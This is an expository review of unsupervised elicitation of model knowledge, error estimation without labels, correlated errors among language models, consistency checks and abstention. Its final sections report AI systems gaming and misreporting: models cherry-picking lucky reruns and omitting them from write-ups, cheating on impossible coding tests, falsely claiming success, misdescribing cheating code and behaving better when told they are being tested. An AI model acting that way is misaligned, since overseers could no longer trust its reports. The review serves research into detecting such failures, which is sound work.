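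The consistency requirement may contribute little to CCS's accuracy. A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most and ignores whether the probabilities add up. It scored 70.1% in the tests by Burns and colleagues, about a point below CCS. Roger (2023) reported in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that even probes with random, untrained weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets when he chose the better of each probe's two readings.

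Roger also trained twenty CCS probes in sequence, each unable to use the directions of the earlier ones. Accuracy hardly fell. On one model, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. One of the inventors of CCS replied that the twenty probes might sort statements into true and false in much the same way, in which case the choice among them would matter little. That may be right for the questions the probes were tested on, but not necessarily for D*.

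### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went back to the model's own predictions and added a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), labels a whole set of examples and looks for labels that fit together. It gives each possible set of labels the score

α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

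The sum measures mutual predictability. The researchers hide one label, show the model all the others, and record the probability it gives to the hidden one. They repeat this for every label and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. α sets how much weight this sum gets relative to contradictions. The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematical problem as correct.

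One of the paper's illustrations has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. A labelling that favours honesty and correct code contains no contradiction, and neither does one that favours honesty and cheating. Suppose the model gives each hidden label a probability of 90% under the first labelling and 20% under the second. The log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.4, for the first and 4 × ln 0.2, or −6.4, for the second, so the first labelling scores higher. Marking all four claims "true" might also score well on predictability, so the method penalises contradictions. When the researchers removed this penalty on a task about chatbot replies, the method almost always gave every example the same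 label.

With 2,560 examples there are 2^2560 possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, resolves any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps the new label if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the label with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. When Δ is 5, this probability is 61% if T is 10 but less than 1% if T is 1. The search can also return to earlier examples and correct them. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

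| Task | Training on outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% | not reported |

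Wen and colleagues thought these results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment using files that contained no labels. Of the tasks in the table, the blog posts are the closest to D*. Human annotators identified the blogger's gender correctly for only 60% of the posts, and the researchers had the answers only because the bloggers had stated their gender. The chatbot task is weaker evidence about going beyond human judgement, since its answer key was a majority vote of four people.

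The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies with Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant. Another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistant. On average, it did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, which is impressive for a method given no labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where correct answers are easiest to establish. A related method did much worse on the same model in the experiment with automated researchers.

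ICM can only bring out a concept that the model already associates with the task. The researchers showed this with an invented preference for poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", counted that one as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing about the idea of a good poem suggests the sun. The researchers could easily see the failure because they had an answer key. Without one, they would have had a coherent set of labels that expressed some other idea of a good poem. A company with unusual rules about what counts as a serious bug could have the same problem.

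A result in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps to explain what ICM searches for. If each label is predicted only from the labels before it, the labels' log probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole set. ICM also uses the labels that come after, but when there are many loosely related examples, these add little, so the two measures roughly agree. ICM therefore searches for something close to the labelling to which the model assigns the highest probability. For a model trained to predict human writing, that could be the labelling a consistent, well-informed person would produce, which need not be the correct one.

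### Simpler methods and a failed replication

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how much of ICM's success simpler methods could reproduce. In one method, bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, then is shown them with its own labels while it labels again. In another, the researchers removed the contradictions from the model's first guesses and trained on the result. This alone almost matched training on correct labels for school mathematics and chatbot replies. For chatbot replies, showing the model a single example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it several correct ones, so on these two tasks the model mostly needed to learn the format.

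The score on common misconceptions may be partly an artefact of the contradiction check, which used information about which answers to a question had the same correct label. If the model could easily identify one answer as false, the check could determine the labels of the others too.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On chatbot replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. They thought it unfair to report the peak, because nobody could find it without correct labels. Most of the simple unsupervised methods gained nothing from additional unlabelled examples, whereas ordinary training gained about ten points from having more than ten times as many correct labels.

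### Three conditions that benchmarks leave out

Many of the same researchers then tested these methods on harder datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued that the usual benchmarks are too easy in three ways: no feature in them is more prominent than truth, right and wrong examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built datasets that removed each of these advantages.

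The experiments compared direct questions, bootstrapping, CCS, PCA and a probe trained on correct labels for the much easier task of judging which of two numbers is larger. Bootstrapping replaced ICM because it uses far less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. The models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, with no training after pre-training.

**Features more prominent than truth.** The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem and asked which was right. When the researchers added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra exclamation marks in one solution reduced most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because these features are less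 prominent to the model.

Telling the model which concept to use did not reliably make the methods find it. When the model was asked directly whether statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact were factually correct, every method except the combined PCA probes described below gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it was asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

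**Unequal numbers of right and wrong examples.** Most of the company's code changes contain no serious bug, so an unlabelled sample of them will be mostly bug-free. This could be a problem for CCS and PCA because both subtract averages. If every claim in the training set is correct, every version ending in "True" is true and every version ending in "False" is false, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the words. Both methods did get much worse when all the mathematical solutions were correct. But when all were incorrect, they did as well as with a balanced set, or better, which this reasoning doesn't predict.

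A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. Each method was scored on the chance that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use the test's own training sequences, scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. No other method exceeded 0.75 when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced set, partly because of distractions such as the length of the answer. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because a weaker model had written some of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could do better than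 chance by recognising that model's style.

**Questions with no correct answer.** The last test mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. The researchers measured the share of the total spread in a method's scores that came from the mathematics. A method that treated both kinds of question alike would get 50%. No method reached 60%, although several judged the mathematics well. CCS had partly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

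This matters especially for fuzzy questions. If the company asked whether a change's design would cause trouble for years, the model might not know, but an unsupervised method could still return a confident answer.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least one follows the truth. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions, reversing any probe that disagreed with the others more often than not. The second was to use the labelled number comparisons to exclude irrelevant concepts. They either trained a CCS probe on both kinds of data or gave more weight to probes that did well on the comparisons. A probe that scored 0.9 on the comparisons received about twenty times the weight of one that scored 0.6.

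Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. The combined PCA probes were the only method that classified the political statements by accuracy rather than leaning, but they classified the news comments by toxicity, as most of the other methods did. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, PCA probes weighted by the easy labels lost accuracy on the mathematics. The researchers also tried the method in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024), which is meant to remove distracting features by grouping similar examples and subtracting averages within each group. It made no appreciable difference to the problem with the professor.

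Labels on easy cases can rule out a probe that follows punctuation or politics, but not a human simulator, which also gets those cases right. Better weighting wouldn't remove this limit.

The tests leave some room for hope because Canavan and colleagues did not try methods that train the whole model, or weak-to-strong methods, and they acknowledged that mixing school mathematics with political opinions is unrealistic. They worry most that such failures could go unnoticed. For example, a developer might use unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss. No answer key exists for that task, so the method could be inadequate for a long time before a catastrophe revealed it. They recommend testing new methods on data that resembles the intended use.

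In the comments on Shrivastava and colleagues' earlier post, a reader worried that developers would add training examples until a method passed the latest benchmark. Someone suggested in reply that the method should also have to pass stress tests built by other people, without exploiting some difference between the tests and reality.

### What the model believes and what people believe

Even a method that passed all three tests might be reporting human opinion rather than the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future unsupervised methods too. A language model benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, because they wrote much of the text it has to predict. A sensible person's beliefs also follow the same consistency rules as the truth, so stricter rules would exclude "Banana" and "Shed" but not a coherent human opinion.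 Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has few enough truth-like features for developers to list them and pick out the right one.

To choose from the list, a developer would need questions on which the candidates differ. When people don't know the answer, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief could be close to 0 or 100%. But when people share a mistake, both features will be close to 0 or 100%. The mixture of mathematics and politics also showed that these methods can give probabilities near 0 or 100% even when a question has no correct answer.

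A better test needs questions that people get wrong in the same way, that the model can get right, and that the researchers can settle without relying on anyone's judgement. Questions about common misconceptions meet the first two conditions, but their answer key contains what well-informed people believe, so a method that draws out those people's opinion would pass. The blog posts meet the last two conditions, and ICM's score on them is some evidence that it can go beyond what people can judge. But the annotators scored not far above chance, so the model may have had no firm human belief to repeat.

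The software company could do better because it can run programs. It could ask its engineers what a long program will do with a particular input, run the program, and keep the cases where most of the engineers were wrong. It would then train one probe on the true results to check that the model's activations contain the answer. If they do, an unsupervised method's answers should match the program's results when the method finds the model's own belief, and the engineers' predictions when it finds human opinion. This would work for crashes and corrupted files, but not for whether the design is good, because no single run can settle that.

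## Estimating errors without labels, and holding back on unfamiliar cases

However the software company trained its reviewer, it still needs to estimate how often the reviewer is wrong on D*. For this it has labelled short changes, unlabelled long changes, and the reviewer's answers about both.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this isn't enough without some assumption about how the two sets differ. Suppose the company knew the right answer for every short change and exactly how common each kind of long change was. It could still work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the long changes only if its assumptions ruled out all but one pattern of right answers. If two patterns remain possible, a model that follows one of them will be more accurate if that pattern is true, and the data can't show whether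 it is. In general, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

Two reasonable assumptions can give different estimates from the same data. Suppose 50 of every 100 short changes edit code that several programs share. Bugs appear in 20 of those 50 changes and in 5 of the other 50. A crude reviewer that flags every edit to shared code raises 30 false alarms and misses 5 bugs, so its error rate is 35%. Among long changes, 60 of every 100 edit shared code.

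| Assumption about long changes | Bugs per 100 | False alarms | Missed bugs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind of change is as risky as before (covariate shift) | 28 | 36 | 4 | 40% |
| Bugs are more common, but buggy and harmless changes each look as before (label shift) | 50 | 20 | 10 | 30% |

Both rows fit everything the company has observed, but the reviewer has become worse in one and better in the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can work for every kind of shift. Covariate shift also requires every kind of long change to occur among the short ones, but a conflict between two parts of a program that are ten thousand lines apart can't occur in a short change.

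### Confidence and corrected judges

Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method, which assumes that a model's confidence means the same thing after the shift. Suppose the reviewer is right about 90% of short changes, and its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 90% of them. The company then uses the share of long changes on which the reviewer's confidence exceeds 0.7 as an estimate of its accuracy on long changes. On most of the image and text datasets, the estimates were off by less than six percentage points on average. When the test images showed kinds of animal or object missing from the training images, the best version of the method was off by 7 to 18 points.

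*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, describes tests of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities chat models gave their answers did not match how often they were right, but answers with higher probabilities were still right more often. Such probabilities can help a developer decide which answers to check first, but they don't directly give an error rate. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tries to correct them without labels. The method reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 on unfamiliar languages, but one version did worse than the uncorrected probabilities on unfamiliar mathematics. Its formal guarantee doesn't cover shifted data.

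A human simulator's confidence would mislead the company most, because it is an estimate of how likely an engineer is to give the same answer. If every engineer would miss a bug, the simulator would miss it too, with high confidence.

The company could instead have an AI judge grade the reviewer's answers, and correct for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones on D. If it accepts 69% of answers about long changes, the reviewer's accuracy a should satisfy 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.69, which gives a = 0.7, or 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this correction works even when the reviewer's accuracy differs between the two sets, as long as the judge's two acceptance rates stay the same. But if the judge accepts 50% of wrong answers about long changes, the reviewer's accuracy is only 47.5%. Wrong answers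 are probably harder to spot in long changes, so the company has little reason to expect the judge's rates to stay the same.

### Two models that agree

Developers can also compare models with each other, which needs no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studied hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 benchmarks, mostly of images. On many of them, plotting the networks' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on ordinary images gave a straight line, once both axes were rescaled. Plotting how often pairs of networks agreed gave almost the same line. A developer can draw the line from agreement alone and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted images. If pairs of reviewers that agree on 90% of short changes agree on 78% of long ones, a reviewer that is right about 90% of short changes should be right about 78% of long ones.

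These estimates were usually off by about two points or less where agreement formed a line, and by about five where it didn't. The exceptions included wildlife photographs and tissue slides, two kinds of image on which Jeon and colleagues' weak-to-strong training recovered almost nothing. A developer can check without labels whether agreement forms a line. But Baek and colleagues needed labels to find that accuracy follows the same line, and they don't claim that it always does. With other types of classifier, the two lines didn't match.

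Without that regularity, we can infer much less from agreement. Suppose two equally accurate reviewers give the same yes-or-no verdict on 80% of long changes. On the other 20%, exactly one of them is wrong, so each reviewer makes half of those errors, or 10% of all changes. If both are also wrong about a share w of all changes, each has an accuracy of 90% − w. If their errors are independent and they do better than chance, their accuracy a satisfies a² + (1 − a)² = 0.8, so a is about 88.7%.

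| Overlap in errors | Both wrong | Accuracy of each | Agreed verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| What independence predicts | 1.3% | 88.7% | 98.4% |
| Large | 20% | 70% | 75% |
| Larger still | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Every row produces 80% agreement, so the company learns only that neither reviewer can be more than 90% accurate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a similar result for panels of AI judges. Without outside evidence or further assumptions, the judges' scores and disagreements can't reveal an error they all share.

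### How much language models' errors overlap

Independent errors are a poor assumption for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

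Adding more models therefore helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges would never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so the 90.9% figure doesn't account for mistakes that the models share with people.

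For 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or about 5%, which is more than twice the rate predicted from the overlaps between pairs of models, though 17 is a small number.

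A model's agreement with itself can mislead too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the results, at least 40 of the 50 answers were the same, and 48% of these majority answers were wrong.

Using models from different families should reduce the overlap, and it does, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the benefit is small. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

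p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ and p₂ both at 20%, both models are wrong on 4% of cases if their errors are independent and on 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues read 15 open models' verdicts from their activations and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share only to 8.2%. Keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces the share to 6.8%. The company would probably gain more from a more accurate second reviewer than from one that is merely different.

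### Answers that contradict each other

A developer can sometimes prove that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the figures must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and test whether the model's answers are related in that way.

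The company could check whether the reviewer's verdict changes when someone renames the variables in a long change, or whether adding a known bug makes the reviewer call the change safer. It could also check whether the reviewer's probabilities are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes the rule that the probabilities of two events must add up to the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. A reviewer that gives 30% to a crash, 20% to corrupted files, 5% to both and 35% to at least one breaks this rule, because the first two numbers add up to 50% and the last two to 40%.

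Such checks can find errors even in systems far better than any person. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, on positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change how good the position is. In about 0.1% of 200,000 positions, doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A targeted search found up to nine times as many inconsistencies as random sampling. GPT-4 was much less consistent as a forecaster. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-3.5 sometimes denied a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

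Passing these checks is little evidence that a model's answers are correct, because a model can be consistently wrong. A human simulator would be about as consistent as the person it simulates. A developer can also remove the contradictions that a check looks for without making the model more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of a check that reworded the questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

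Gorbett and colleagues measured how much consistency checks miss when two models agree. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. These contradictions reveal 6 shared errors without any labels. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Without labels, these cases look the same as agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no other statistic from the same unlabelled verdicts can guarantee more than 6 shared errors without an assumption about which claims are true.

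On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but contradictions proved only 2% to 11% of it false. The check also misses more errors as models become more consistent, because it finds errors only through contradictions.

### Abstaining and asking for help

If the company can't estimate the error rate on long changes, it could have the reviewer decline to judge them. Plaut, whose agenda develops this idea, argues that AI systems will inevitably meet situations unlike their training, and that the training data sometimes can't settle what to do there. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter can't know whether it is allowed to break a vase in its way. It should notice that the situation is unfamiliar, then ask a person or do something safe, such as taking no action.

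Trial and error can't replace asking when a mistake is permanent. In Plaut's example, an agent chooses between two actions, one that brings a high reward for ever and one that brings none. If it can learn only by trying them, it can't find out which is better until its choice is permanent. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor to ask can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Both its total shortfall in reward and its total number of requests grow more slowly than the number of decisions. For example, if requests grew with the square root of the number of decisions, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 decisions but only 1,000 times in its first million.

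The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that it can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. It also limits the complexity of the rules to be learned. For D*, the comparison with the mentor matters more, because if the engineers miss 20% of the bugs in long changes, an agent that does as well as they do may miss them too. For an unfamiliar programming language, asking for help would be enough.

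A second theorem, by Liaw and Plaut, covers an agent that has no mentor. It assumes that the agent can always abstain for a reward of zero, that acting on the most familiar cases earns a positive reward, and that the reward for acting can't fall suddenly as cases become less familiar. If acting earns 1 point on the most familiar case, and the reward falls by at most 2 points per unit of distance from that case, then acting within half a unit can't be worse than abstaining. The agent gradually tries cases further out, where its losses are still limited, and abstains on very distant ones. In the long run, its average reward approaches that of the best possible policy, provided the cases are drawn independently from one pool. But the agent learns from the reward it receives each time it acts, and the company may never find out whether a long change that the reviewer called safe really was safe.

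Recognising unfamiliar cases is also hard in practice. Plaut and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When they moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar cases did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods had a fixed chance of asking at every step. This worked because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin, and missing it does no harm in this game.

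Plaut and colleagues told 12 language models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. Across 144 tasks that involved tools such as web browsers, this instruction raised an AI judge's average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment didn't compare this instruction with one that only mentioned safety, so the option to quit may not have caused the gain.

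Without such prompting, models often answer when they shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions. Larger models were no better at abstaining, and training for reasoning made models worse at it while improving their answers to other questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent a problem as having no solution but don't indicate this in their answers, which suggests that training could help. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to reply "I don't know". But many of the questions in these tests lack information or rest on a false assumption. A model could learn to decline these and still confidently answer questions in D*, which have right answers that people can't confirm.

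A case can also look familiar even though people can't check it. Methods for detecting unfamiliar cases compare a case with the training data, but membership of D* depends on what people can judge. If the company trains its reviewer on long changes with the engineers' flawed labels, long changes become familiar, and unfamiliarity no longer prompts the reviewer to ask about them. A fifty-line change can look like thousands of others and still cause a crash because of something in another program that the reviewer isn't shown. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that ignoring variables the text doesn't reveal can make performance estimates too optimistic.

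Plaut concedes that a misaligned model would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking for help. The approach is intended as part of training, to produce a model that is unsure what people want and so has a reason to ask, rather than as a way to catch a misaligned model later. Even a model trained this way would need some sign that its engineers would get a particular long change wrong.

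## Current models on hard-to-check work, and the dispute over automated safety research

Most experiments so far used small or old models on questions that somebody could answer. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, and people already give them research tasks whose results are hard to judge. These models do best on work that a computer can check.

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Another OpenAI proof, discussed in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to an optimisation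 problem. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

People can trust such a proof without following it, because it also exists in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. A proof too long for anyone to read can therefore belong to D.

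The program checks only the theorem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), a committee of outside experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) accepted another of these proofs but said the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit.

The way developers train models probably explains some of this success. Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up on three measures, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

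### Research without an answer key

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested models on both easy-to-check and hard-to-check work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models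 scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

An Epoch AI test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), shows in more detail what can go wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither had seen the recent paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to do the whole project, from first ideas to the final write-up.

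Neither came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it. But Sol's method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye corrected for that and left out improvements that broke the task's terms, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both write-ups suggested otherwise. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Because scores vary randomly between runs, this makes a useless method look good. If the score of a single run typically varies by one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average without any real improvement. The models' working notes show that they knew this, and those of Fable 5 give the chance of a luckier score as the only reason for repeating its runs. Its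 final write-up referred to these reruns only briefly, and Sol left its own out altogether. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the human one. It didn't mention its source, but it had searched the code it was given for the method's initials. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several bad results. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

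This project was open-ended, but its result was a score that Epoch AI could measure again. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test models on research questions that have no such score. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, points out that most earlier tests of AI research covered only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

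Two projects are a very small sample, and the judges may have favored their own answers. But they had spent months on the same problem, which few people who receive a report from an AI agent have done, so they were unusually well placed to find mistakes.

Models also perform unevenly on everyday office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its combined benchmark index.

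### Choosing between safety proposals

AI safety researchers constantly have to decide which ideas deserve more work, often long before any experiment could settle the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make these decisions, using 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, and two of them scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

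These results are imprecise because there are so few pairs. The 95% range around a score of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, and a model that guessed at random would score below 45% about once in six attempts. The rerun suggests that the large gains in mathematics have not brought similar gains in judging proposals, but it doesn't show that newer models are worse at it.

The labels are also a problem because they record which proposal experts preferred, and even people matched those preferences only about three-quarters of the time. As with the engineers' verdicts on long changes, a model that judged better than the experts would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

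### Failures that somebody caught

We know about all these failures because Owen and Bye read the models' notes, and Kirgis and colleagues found judges who already knew the subject. The results don't include any errors they missed.

The number of errors reviewers find depends on how many there are and what share they catch. Suppose reviewers find a false claim in 4% of a model's reports. If they catch 80% of false claims, the true rate is 5%, but if they catch only 10%, it is 40%. A fall from 8% to 4% after an update could mean that the model makes half as many false claims, or that it makes as many as before but they are harder to spot.

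Impossible tasks avoid part of this problem. If no program can pass a set of tests honestly, any claim of success is false, and nobody has to judge the work. Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results from spring 2026, published in system cards, which are developers' own reports on new models. Claude Opus 4.7, by default, tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

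The newest models from at least some companies appear to do better. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own results in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These scenarios differ from the ones in the system cards, so we can't measure the improvement by comparing the two sets of results.

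A low rate of cheating can also be partly an illusion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) reports some quick and tentative tests in which Fable 5.2 at first seemed hardly to cheat. An automatic grader had marked a few of its solutions as cheating, but the model's descriptions of them sounded so innocent that the human reader nearly concluded the grader was wrong. The code showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed what its solutions did. On a task in D*, there would be no short piece of code to settle the question. The model also cheated less when its instructions mentioned that the environment was a test of behaviour.

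### A convincing assessment that is wrong

Such errors matter most when the research is about whether an AI system is safe. AI companies already hand much of their research to AI agents. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A common plan for aligning systems far beyond human ability is to hand over more of this work as the agents improve, until they do most of it.

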